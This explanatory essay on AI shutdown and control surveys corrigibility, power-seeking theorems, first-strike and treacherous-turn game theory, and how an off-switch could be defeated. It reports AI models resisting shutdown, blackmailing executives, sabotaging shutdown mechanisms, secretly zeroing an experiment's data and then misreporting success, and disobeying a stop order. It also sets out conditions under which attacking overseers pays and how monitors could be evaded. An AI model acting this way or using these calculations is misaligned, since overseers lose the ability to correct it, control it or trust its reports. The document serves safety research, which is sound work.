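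Exact agreement isn't necessary, though. Suppose the agent gives a weight $w$ to the human's score and the rest to its own 5. A perfect overseer would stop it only in the bad case, so it is willing to defer if it also dislikes the bad case overall:

$$-20w+5(1-w)<0$$

This holds whenever $w$ is above 0.2. An agent could therefore put most of the weight on its own goal and still accept the stop, as long as the harm was large compared with what it would gain. It would need to care more if the harm were smaller. For example, if the harm to people were only 5, $w$ would have to be above 0.5.

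If the agent gives people's interests too little weight, some of the other approaches might still work, since they don't require it to share human goals. The ranking of commands by Benavoli and colleagues and Thornley's indifference to lifespan could in principle be combined with many goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it, using the agent's own predictions of what it would otherwise have achieved. All of these approaches move the difficulty to training, where developers still have to give the agent the intended preferences and check that it has them. *The Veto Variable* relays a more hopeful suggestion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce a stable disposition.

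Otherwise, the agent will leave its switch alone only if it would lose more by tampering than it would gain. In the example with the contracts, the agent loses 1.5 by deferring, so losing 2 by tampering would be enough to deter it. Perez notes that Thornley leaves open whether manipulating the button could always require an agent to give up more than it would be willing to. The overseers would have to keep that loss above the value the agent puts on everything it could do by staying on, which could be very large for a patient agent with goals opposed to theirs.

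## When an agent would gain by striking first

A penalty for tampering works only while the overseers can still impose it, so it would not deter an agent that could take control from them completely. As *The Off-Switch Game* pointed out, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, so an agent whose goals conflict with its overseers' has a reason to strike first. But an early attempt would probably fail and end in a shutdown, so the agent behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and then strikes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. If the argument is right, years of good conduct are only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

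### Why most goals favour staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro expected any sufficiently advanced AI, whatever its purpose, to have drives to protect itself and acquire resources, among other drives. Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises that theorem.

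The theorem considers every goal that can be made by rearranging the same scores among outcomes. Suppose an agent can move to any one of ten situations and will then stay there for good, and one of the ten is being switched off. If ten different scores are assigned to the situations in every possible order, being switched off gets the top score in only a tenth of the orders. In the other nine tenths, the agent does better by staying on. More generally, Turner and colleagues proved that keeping more futures open is the best choice under at least as many of these goals as closing them off.

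This result is about a collection of goals, and Thorstad doubts that it is good evidence about any agent people would build. He imagines replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. With 100 such states in the example above, the same method would predict that about 92% of agents would choose to count sheep forever. A sensible agent would presumably treat all these states as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

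Developers also don't pick goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly account for this by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with such a goal will probably avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. The result seems less worrying for an agent that received many stop commands in training, since fewer goals that resist shutdown would fit its experience.

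An agent that wants to stay on may still not want to overthrow anybody. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. However, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that theorems of this kind predict more about agents that have a chance of near-absolute power. Overseers have most reason to fear these cases. In many ordinary situations, the theorems predict little because no option clearly offers more power than the others.

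### What an agent must want and be able to do

Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists the conditions an AI must meet before it would seize power for reasons like these. It has to make plans, act on them and stick to them long enough to finish. It has to consider taking power as an option when it plans. It also has to care about how its actions affect the world, over a long enough period for the power to be useful. An agent that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to break into another company's computers, even if the extra computing would help.

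Finally, taking power has to look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith's framework comes down roughly to this comparison, where $q$ is the chance of success:

$$q\,(\text{pay-out}-\text{inhibition})+(1-q)\,(\text{value of failing})>\text{value of behaving}$$

Inhibition is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal 10 million dollars from her company and go on the run, with a 50% chance of success. Suppose she values her present life at 10, the money at 60 and failure at −30, and her scruples about lying and stealing lower the value of stealing by 20. Stealing is then worth −5, less than her present life, so she keeps her job. Without the scruples it would be worth 15, and she would steal. If success were certain, stealing would be worth 40 even with the scruples.

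Carlsmith thinks much of the older literature assumes that the AI would be certain to succeed. It concentrates on an AI with what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to take over the world. If such an AI could also take over easily in many different ways, it would not have to worry about failing, and it could probably find a way that didn't violate its scruples. Even a slight preference for being in charge might then be enough to make it try. For an AI that could fail, all the terms matter, and overseers can work on several at once.

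Companies are already trying to build AI that can plan and carry out long projects, so Carlsmith expects future systems to meet the conditions about planning and caring about results more or less by default. He is much less sure that taking power would be their best option.

### How likely an attack has to be to succeed

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on that choice. An agent earns a reward $r$ at each step while it runs. It values each step's reward at a fraction $g$ of the previous step's, so a patient agent has a $g$ close to 1. As long as its overseers are in control, there is a chance $p$ at each step that they shut it down for good. It can instead pay a one-off cost $C$ to seize control, after which nobody can ever stop it. The two options are worth

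$$\text{staying}=\frac{r}{1-g(1-p)}\qquad\qquad\text{seizing control}=\frac{g\,r}{1-g}-C$$

With a reward of 1 per step, $g=0.99$ and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, staying is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost $C$. The agent gains by attacking if $C$ is below 48.75. A very impatient agent with $g=0.5$ would not attack even if $C$ were zero and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at each step. Saklakov represents an agent that shares human values by making $C$ so large that it never attacks.

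Saklakov describes Turner's theorem as covering almost all goals, which is a stronger claim than Turner and colleagues proved. The two formulas don't depend on that claim, but they assume that an attack always succeeds, so they leave out the chance of failure, which is the usual reason for not attacking someone stronger.

The following extension is not in Saklakov's paper. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $q$, costs nothing, and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Attacking is then worth $q\,g\,r/(1-g)$, which is more than staying if

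$$q>\frac{1-g}{g\,\bigl(1-g(1-p)\bigr)}$$

For an agent with $g=0.99$ and a reward of 1 per step, this gives:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of staying | An attack pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9% |

An agent that expects to last about ten steps has so little to lose that even an attack that will probably fail is worth trying, while one that expects to last about 1,000 steps needs to be nearly sure of winning. Frequent arbitrary shutdowns therefore give an agent more reason to attack, because they shorten the time it expects to last.

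Shutdowns reserved for misconduct discourage a first strike. If a well-behaved agent is never shut down, behaving is worth 100 to it, slightly more than an attack that is certain to succeed, because seizing control takes up one step. An attack is worth less if the overseers might stop it, about 79 if they would defeat it 20% of the time. But that is still much more than the 50 the agent would get by behaving if the overseers shut down agents at random, with a 1% chance at each step.

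In practice overseers have to act on suspicion, so they will sometimes shut down innocent agents. The monitor in the earlier false-alarm example wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent agent-days. If each alarm led to permanent deletion and each step was a day, innocent agents would be in the first row of the table. Pausing an agent and restarting it after a check would do it far less harm. Ordinary product cycles may be a bigger problem, since a company that replaces its models every few months gives each one a short future however well it behaves. A short future matters only if the model cares about its own continued operation or about a goal its successor won't pursue.

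### Waiting for better odds

Saklakov's agent attacks at once or never, because waiting does not improve its position. An agent that is getting stronger has a third option, the treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until an attack is more likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of success is 60% today, with $g=0.99$ and a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Attacking today is worth about 59, and never attacking is worth 50. If the agent could raise its chance to 95% by waiting 20 steps, waiting and then attacking would be worth about 80, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime.

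If the same improvement took 100 steps, waiting would be worth only about 56, so the agent would do better to attack today. Frequent replacement could therefore push a hostile agent to attack earlier, while it is weaker. This might suit the overseers, since a failed attack would warn them, but the attack would still have a 60% chance of succeeding.

There is some evidence that models can follow the waiting strategy. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude. The model wrote that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed all its evaluations. Because the misalignment was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training leads to this strategy.

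An agent that never resists shutdown has no reason to wait like this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent gains nothing by deceiving people to avoid a shutdown, so its overseers could stop it as soon as they noticed it misbehaving. But it is hard to tell apart from an agent that accepts shutdown commands only because it is still too weak to refuse them.

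Tests of ability don't settle the matter either. Mohseni considers overseers who would halt any highly capable AI if they recognised it. If such AIs are not too common, then each of them gains by hiding its ability, provided that

$$\text{cost of hiding}<(1-\text{chance of detection})\times\text{value of continuing}$$

If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch concealment 30% of the time, the AI gains by hiding an ability as long as the drawbacks of hiding it amount to less than 70. The same is true of a well-meaning AI that values continuing, so proof that a model had concealed an ability would not prove that it was hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. A tripwire that also required evidence of bad conduct would give a well-meaning model less reason to hide its abilities, but it would go off later.

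### When both sides expect an attack

So far the overseers have been part of the agent's surroundings, shutting it down at some fixed rate. But they can see these incentives too, and may want to act first. Salib and Goldstein, who are respectively a law professor and a philosopher, model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it totally. In each cell the AI's payoff comes first:

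| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst humans can do to it.

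They assume these payoffs rather than measure them, and note that other games are possible. They also limit the analysis to AI of roughly human ability, which could either win or lose a conflict.

A good exit move gives the AI a reason to hold back, but it doesn't give the overseers one. Suppose overseers can defeat 90% of attacks, and a defeated AI gets nothing. An unprovoked attack is then worth 500 to the AI instead of 5,000, so it would rather hold back as long as its overseers do. But the overseers still gain by attacking, and an AI that expects this has nothing to lose by fighting. An exit therefore prevents a fight only if the AI can also count on the overseers not to use it without cause.

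Saklakov's version of the game is more hopeful about the overseers, who would rather keep a cooperative AI than shut it down, so peace is possible whenever the AI would lose by fighting. The two models differ on whether people would get rid of an AI that was causing no trouble. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gladly replace it with one that shares 80%. That is plausible when a better model is ready, but less so when the alternative is no model at all, given how much customers lose when a model is withdrawn.

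### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

Countries sometimes can't make a deal to avoid war, even when fighting would badly harm both sides. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in the 1990s, and Robert Powell developed the idea further. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies their work to AI.

Suppose two sides could go to war over something worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the value. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because they have no history of wars to learn from and an AI's benchmark score can't be converted into its chance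 of victory. People may also find it hard to take a machine seriously as an opponent.

A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds of winning a fight, if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose overseers and an AI have 100 to divide now and another 100 later. A fight now destroys a fifth of both amounts, and the winner keeps the rest. The overseers have an 80% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 128 to them. Later their chance will be only 10%, so they could expect just 8 from fighting over the second 100, and the AI will need to leave them no more than that. Even if the AI gave them the whole 100 now, they would end up with 108, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

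Both sides would be better off if the AI gave the overseers 65 each time. The overseers would get 130, and the AI would get 70 instead of the 32 it can expect from a fight now. The AI might sincerely promise this, but the promise wouldn't bind it later, when it was stronger and would gain by breaking its word. The declining side is therefore tempted to strike while the rising power is still weak, and a rising power that understands this may try to strike even earlier. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, an attempt to stop a rival before it became more dangerous.

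For overseers, striking early could mean halting development while they still can. Mohseni shows that halting can forfeit a future both sides would have preferred, but that overseers are right to do it if they would otherwise end up worse off and the AI cannot make a binding commitment. A commitment device would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it, so Mohseni recommends building such devices while people still have leverage.

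An agreement about the off switch itself is especially awkward because, as Goldstein points out, accepting a working switch weakens the AI and so leaves it less able to hold the overseers to what they promised in return. He also relays Fearon's later argument that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually, but that a sudden shift is more dangerous. This is one reason Goldstein suggests capping how fast AI systems improve.

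The theory treats humanity as a single player that looks ahead, but real overseers have mostly waited too long. Moctezuma did, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to wait too. An AI that noticed this would have less reason to fear being stopped early, and so less reason to hurry, but it could also use the extra time to prepare.

### Rights, trade and rewards

To reassure an AI, people could promise not to delete it. Salib and Goldstein consider a legal right against deletion and forced reprogramming that would still let people make the AI work for them. In their example, an AI that obeyed might get 1,500 and its human masters 3,500, and neither would gain by changing course. But this result depends on the exact value of a one-sided attack. If an attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would give the AI the more than 1,000 it needs and humans the more than 3,000 they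 need. The promise would also be hard to believe, since people would profit from breaking it.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a small trade like this, but not a contract not to start a war, because the winner of the war would control the courts. Each trade would benefit both sides, and either side would lose all its future trades by attacking.

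In Salib and Goldstein's example, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, just more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. This ignores impatience. They say that accounting for it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but with these numbers that is true only for an extremely patient agent. If each trade is worth a fraction $g$ of the one before, an endless series is worth $3/(1-g)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $g$ is above 0.9994. For an agent with $g=0.99$, all future trades together are worth only 300. Larger trades or a smaller gain from attacking would reduce the patience required, and Salib and Goldstein call the numbers schematic. Patience makes an agent more willing to fight for its future in Saklakov's model but more willing to trade for it here, so its effect depends on whether the agent expects its overseers to let it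 have a future.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can reduce violence between people. Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other, and in an experiment, Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Germany and Russia traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and some historians think Germany fought partly to stop Russia's rise. Even in the model, trade only makes peace possible, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking.

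One objection is that an AI with property could use it to become strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on an AI buying weapons or political influence, or improving itself without human oversight. They also argue that rights can't make conflict more likely, because their model already predicts conflict without them. But if that prediction is wrong, and an AI without rights would probably have stayed peaceful, giving it wealth adds a new danger.

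Mohseni objects that trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI better than people at everything could gain by leaving them the less valuable work, as a busy surgeon gains by hiring a typist who types more slowly than she does. They concede that this argument could fail if people needed the same scarce energy as the AI, or if the AI became so powerful that it no longer had to choose between tasks.

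The proposal would also weaken the overseers' exits somewhat, because an owner could no longer destroy an AI at will. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override these rights if an AI attempted a takeover. That may be too late, and they acknowledge that withdrawing rights could be hard once AI systems were part of everyday life. They still want people to keep their exits. They point out that an off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack less attractive to an AI, as would a system that could cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency.

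Overseers could also reward good conduct without changing the law, for example by giving a cooperative AI some computing time for its own projects, which in Carlsmith's terms raises the value of behaving. In Saklakov's model with a 1% chance of shutdown, doubling the agent's reward while it cooperates raises the value of staying from 50.25 to 100.5, more than the 99 it would get from a successful attack. But this assumes that the agent would earn only its old reward of 1 per step after seizing control. If control of the world's computers were worth 10 per step, a successful attack would be worth 990, and even an 11% chance of success would make attacking the better choice. A modest reward can therefore deter an agent with limited ambitions, but an agent that always wants more has to believe that it would probably lose.

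## How an exit can be removed before anyone uses it

An exit needs four steps to work, so an agent that wanted to keep running could disable it without overpowering anyone by disrupting one of those steps, possibly months before anyone thought of using the exit. Nobody knows how well today's exits would withstand such an attempt. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers could not yet say whether people would be able to stop a system designed to evade them.

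| Step | What would defeat it | What the overseers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | False or missing evidence | Nothing unusual |
| Decide | Persuasion, threats or delay | Good reasons to wait |
| Carry out | Control of the stop mechanism | An order that has no effect |
| Keep stopped | Copies running elsewhere | A successful stop, then more trouble |

Only a broken stop mechanism would be obvious at the time. In the other cases, the overseers could still believe they had a working exit.

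Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause several failures at once. They say it would try to arrange four together, a combination they call "not a conjunction of bad luck": a developer that won't act, a developer that can't, credentials and monitoring that the system has turned against their owner, and people who can't agree in time that it is out of control.

Overseers have more reason to suspect a hostile agent when several of these failures happen together. Suppose each of the four has a 5% chance of arising by accident in any given incident. If the accidents were independent, all four would coincide in one incident out of 160,000. Suppose also that one incident in 1,000 involves a hostile agent, which causes all four failures 10% of the time. Overseers who see all four should then be about 94% sure that a hostile agent is involved. These figures are invented, and real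 accidents do cluster, since one network fault can break several things. Still, several simultaneous failures are a good reason to stop the system before investigating.

### False evidence

An agent could defeat the first step just by reporting that all is well. A model did this in a simulation described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which tested models for harmful behaviour in fictional workplaces. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a safety project whose team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected, but the project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post messages.

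Gemini wrote in its reasoning that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and restart it. Instead, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, so the run finished normally but changed nothing. It then reported that the run had completed successfully, without mentioning the zeros.

The project lead found out only because she asked direct questions before release, including whether the run had used the approved data. Gemini then admitted the change and the concealment. Asking such questions takes little effort, but it works only on a model that won't lie outright. Perez cites a 2024 study in which models tried to disable their oversight and kept up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions.

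Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in eight more it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though they interfered openly without permission in about a third of those runs. An agent that interferes openly still overrides its overseers, but they know about it.

With so few runs, Gemini's true rate in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in its 20 runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so their search was more likely to find failures in those two models than in others, which might have failed in scenarios nobody tried.

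Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the result. The scenario concerned an experiment that the model disliked, not its own shutdown, although Lynch and colleagues report similar behaviour from an agent that was facing shutdown. Google reported in October 2026 that its newer Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in the company's own tests. Those tests were different, but the figure of 11 in 20 should not be taken to describe Google's current models.

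Overseers can also miss misbehaviour that nobody is hiding. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a ready-made safety filter over 400 records of an agent's actions, 80 of which contained something risky. The filter flagged six records, only one of which was among the 80. A filter built for this job would presumably do better, but a company that bought this one and saw almost no alarms might conclude that its agents were behaving well.

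### Persuasion and pressure

Even overseers with good evidence have to decide to act on it, and an agent might persuade them not to. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

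The donations make this better evidence than a questionnaire, because people gave up their own money. But someone deciding whether to donate has little reason to expect manipulation, while an engineer watching a dangerous system should expect it and may have instructions not to discuss a shutdown with the system at all. The study doesn't show that an AI could talk such an engineer out of pressing a button. However, the agent might not need to win the argument, because it would gain time if it could keep the overseers disagreeing.

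The rules for deciding on a stop could matter as much as how persuasive the agent is. Suppose three people oversee an agent that has a 30% chance of talking each of them out of a stop. If any one of them can order a stop alone, the agent has to persuade all three, and its chance of doing so is about 3%. If all three have to agree, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance rises to about 66%. An argument that works on one person may well work on the others, so the real difference would be smaller. Letting any one person stop the agent also leads to more wrongful stops.

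An agent could instead use threats to keep an overseer from stopping it. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected an AI agent's proposed change to the code. The agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Nobody was trying to shut this agent down, but an agent could respond the same way to an overseer who decides to stop it.

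In 2025, Anthropic tested models in a simulated company that was threatening to decommission them. To avoid being shut down, the models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs, according to Perez. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest. In another version, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

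Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the 96% rate for Claude Opus 4 no longer describes Anthropic's newer models. But a developer can train against a published test, and a model that has stopped blackmailing people in one fictional scenario may still misbehave in another. Lynch and colleagues found new failures by writing new scenarios.

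### From 96% to 16%

Chen and colleagues tried to measure misbehaviour under more ordinary conditions. They used language models to write workplace scenarios and kept 1,396 of them after quality checks. Nobody in these scenarios asks the agent to do anything wrong, and it always has a harmless way to solve its problem. But each scenario includes some fact that might prompt it to misbehave, such as a plan to replace it. The agent could use software tools up to ten times per run. Another model judged whether the agent had taken a risky action, and agreed with human reviewers in 95% of the 60 cases they checked.

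Across 21 models, agents took a risky action in 20.9% of scenarios. The rate was 26.0% when cutting corners would save effort, but only 15.8% when the temptation was to resist shutdown or restrictions. Agents resorted to blackmail in only 0.3% of the scenarios designed to tempt them into it.

The 15.8% figure covers whatever risky action each scenario was meant to provoke, including leaks of private data, which might do nothing to keep the agent running. It is therefore not the share of shutdowns that models resisted.

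The fall from 96% to 16% also doesn't mean that models improved that much, because the tests were so different, including in how much pressure they put on the models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was in both tests, blackmailed the executive in 80% of runs in Anthropic's simulation but took a risky action of any kind in only 20% of a sample of 400 scenarios from Chen and colleagues.

Perez concludes that such experiments show what models can do, but not how often they do it. The dilemmas are artificial, models often suspect a test, and nobody has comparable figures for real use. The scenarios from Chen and colleagues are milder but still designed to tempt the agent. GPT-4.1 took a risky action in 21.25% of cases when told the scenario was real, and in 18.75% when told it was simulated. The difference of ten scenarios out of 400 could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think models behave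 better when they believe the stakes are real.

A model may also ignore a stop order for reasons that many people would share. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a 35,000-dollar payment to himself from his investors. In one run, it discovered this and told a lawyer. The founder ordered it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Some readers will think it did the right thing, but it disobeyed its overseer because it had decided he was in the wrong. An agent that was mistaken about its overseer could reason the same way.

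### Switches within reach

Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They did so in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions explicitly said to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction to the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages, made most models more likely to resist.

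The 97% is the highest rate, not a typical one, and the models included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. But the experiments also point to a design weakness that doesn't depend on these rates, which is that the mechanism was kept where the models could change it and so sabotage it.

Perez points out that a language model only produces output, which a separate program turns into actions. If a model writes a request to send an email, no email goes out until a program with access to the account carries out the request. This program is conventional software, so people can cut off its access or close its accounts, whatever the model writes. Perez therefore wants people to be able to stop an agent through controls it cannot alter.

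Keeping the off switch out of an agent's reach is good advice, but a company could easily break it by accident. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its passwords and user accounts because the work is tedious. The agent could then restore its own access after somebody revoked it.

### Copies elsewhere

Software engineers already design systems to keep running when someone cuts the power to some of their machines, whether by accident or on purpose. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they consider a single point of failure a serious flaw. An AI service built to this standard would be hard to switch off even if nobody had intended it to resist shutdown.

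*Un-unpluggability*, another version of the essay, adds that how hard a system is to unplug depends on both the system and its surroundings, and that a capable system could make itself hard to unplug. The most direct way would be to copy itself. If an agent had copies in 100 places, and the authorities had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all.

A large model would be awkward to copy secretly, however. Sending Kimi K2.5's 600 gigabytes of weights would take 80 minutes at one gigabit per second, but five and a half days if the developer limited the connection to 10 megabits per second. The limit would hardly affect ordinary use, since a million words of English text take up only a few megabytes. It would give overseers time to notice the transfer, provided that the agent could not change the limit. It would not help if the developer had already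 published the weights.

When an agent gets onto other people's computers, its weights often stay on the developer's servers, and those computers only run a program that sends requests to the model. The developer can then stop the agent everywhere by refusing the requests. This is much easier than finding 100 copies, but the developer has to know which requests come from the agent.

### Strategies nobody would recognise

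Researchers know about the misbehaviour in these tests because they could recognise it. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith worries most about strategies that people would miss. An advanced AI might gain power in a way that no human would have thought of, so nobody could block it beforehand. Or people might watch the AI carry out its plan and see nothing wrong.

People may be unable to block every plan in advance, even when they could have thought of each one. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The second may realise there are countless ways to steal it, most of which look innocent until it is too late.

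Watching what the agent does is easier, because the overseers then have to recognise only the plan it has chosen. But they can rarely check everything. If an agent needs five harmful actions to escape and the overseers check one action in 1,000, all five go unchecked 99.5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, the overseers would have to check about 37% of the agent's actions. If they recognised only half of the harmful actions they saw, they would have to check about 74%. They also have to check quickly, because an agent that takes all five actions within a minute will have finished before a review the next morning.

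AI reviewers could check far more than humans could, and far faster. Carlsmith thinks that robustly restricting a superintelligent agent would require superhuman help, both to foresee its plans and to recognise them in progress. A stronger claim is that only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence. If that is true, overseers have a serious problem, because any AI able to stop the agent would be as dangerous as the agent and might join it.

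Carlsmith's own claim allows for help from many weaker systems working together, or from specialised ones that don't act as agents. The main requirement is that overseers can trust the helpers not to plot against them. A very weak model may be trustworthy because it can't plot effectively, but another copy of the suspect agent is not. Overseers can test an untrusted reviewer by slipping it fake examples of bad behaviour and checking that it reports them. But a superintelligent reviewer might recognise the fakes, and Carlsmith calls relying on such reviewers "an extremely dicey game".

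He is therefore most optimistic about restricting weaker AI systems, which could then help with stronger ones. He thinks that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, developers will probably also need a mature science of shaping what AI systems want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. On the website for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, their short answer to whether people can just pull the plug is "A smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue." They also say that developers won't keep an AI in a box.

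In its account of the book, The Spectator points out that an AI that had to trick, bribe or frighten people would be showing its weakness, because they could still unplug it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, or arrange for a plague that only it could cure. With the plague, people would still be able to unplug the AI but would be afraid to.

If an AI is far enough ahead of its overseers, this argument is hard to fault, since an overseer who learns of the danger only after the escape has no exit left. The argument is less clear about how far ahead the AI would have to be. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in. That counts against the idea that every escape goes unnoticed, but those agents were well short of superintelligent, and nobody can count unnoticed escapes. The incident also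 supports the pair's blunt answer about boxes, because OpenAI had meant to contain the agents.

### What an agent would still have to overcome

Many of the obstacles to pre-emption are physical. An agent that has altered every log and password still can't stop a technician from opening a circuit breaker unless it can influence the technician or somebody else in the building. The agent also depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain would risk destroying itself. The AI therefore has a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them a way to switch it off.

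In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to arguments that go straight from advanced intelligence to human extinction. They want separate evidence for each step, and they don't accept brilliant performance on a mental task as evidence for all of them. If a takeover needed six steps and each had a 70% chance of working, it would succeed only 12% of the time. But they also warn that blocking one route may leave others open. With ten independent routes like this one, there would be a 71% chance that at least one worked, assuming that a failed attempt didn't expose the agent.

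An agent might hesitate to tamper with an exit because a failed attempt would often expose it. Tampering protects the agent from a stop that may never come, at the risk of provoking one now. Suppose an agent needs to feed its overseers false logs for 30 days while it prepares its escape, and they have a 5% chance of finding out each day. It would go undetected for the full 30 days only 21% of the time, or 74% of the time if the daily chance were 1%. Even fairly poor monitoring can therefore deter a slow plan, though it does little against a fast one.

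Weaker systems will probably also try before stronger ones do, and people can learn from the attempts they catch. Researchers have already learned a good deal from models that sabotaged experiments or shutdown mechanisms in tests. But Perez relays a warning from Carlsmith's earlier work that a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts its overseers would catch, and may make only those they would miss. If the number of incidents falls as models improve, the models may be safer or they may be harder to catch. To tell the difference, researchers need tests in which they know what a model could have got away with.

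Carlsmith suggests testing the safeguards by attacking them. If an escape would take five steps, testers can attempt each one separately, so that succeeding at one doesn't let anything out. If they fail at a step, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the real agent might find something they missed.

Overseers can also put their exits where the agent has no access. A hand-operated breaker or a chip that needs an outside licence protects the third step much better than a stop command stored on the agent's own machine. But a switch the agent can't touch is no help if the agent also writes the only reports its overseers read. They would also need evidence from another source. A separate power meter, for example, could show that a supposedly idle system was working hard, as long as somebody read the meter directly and didn't rely on a figure from the agent.
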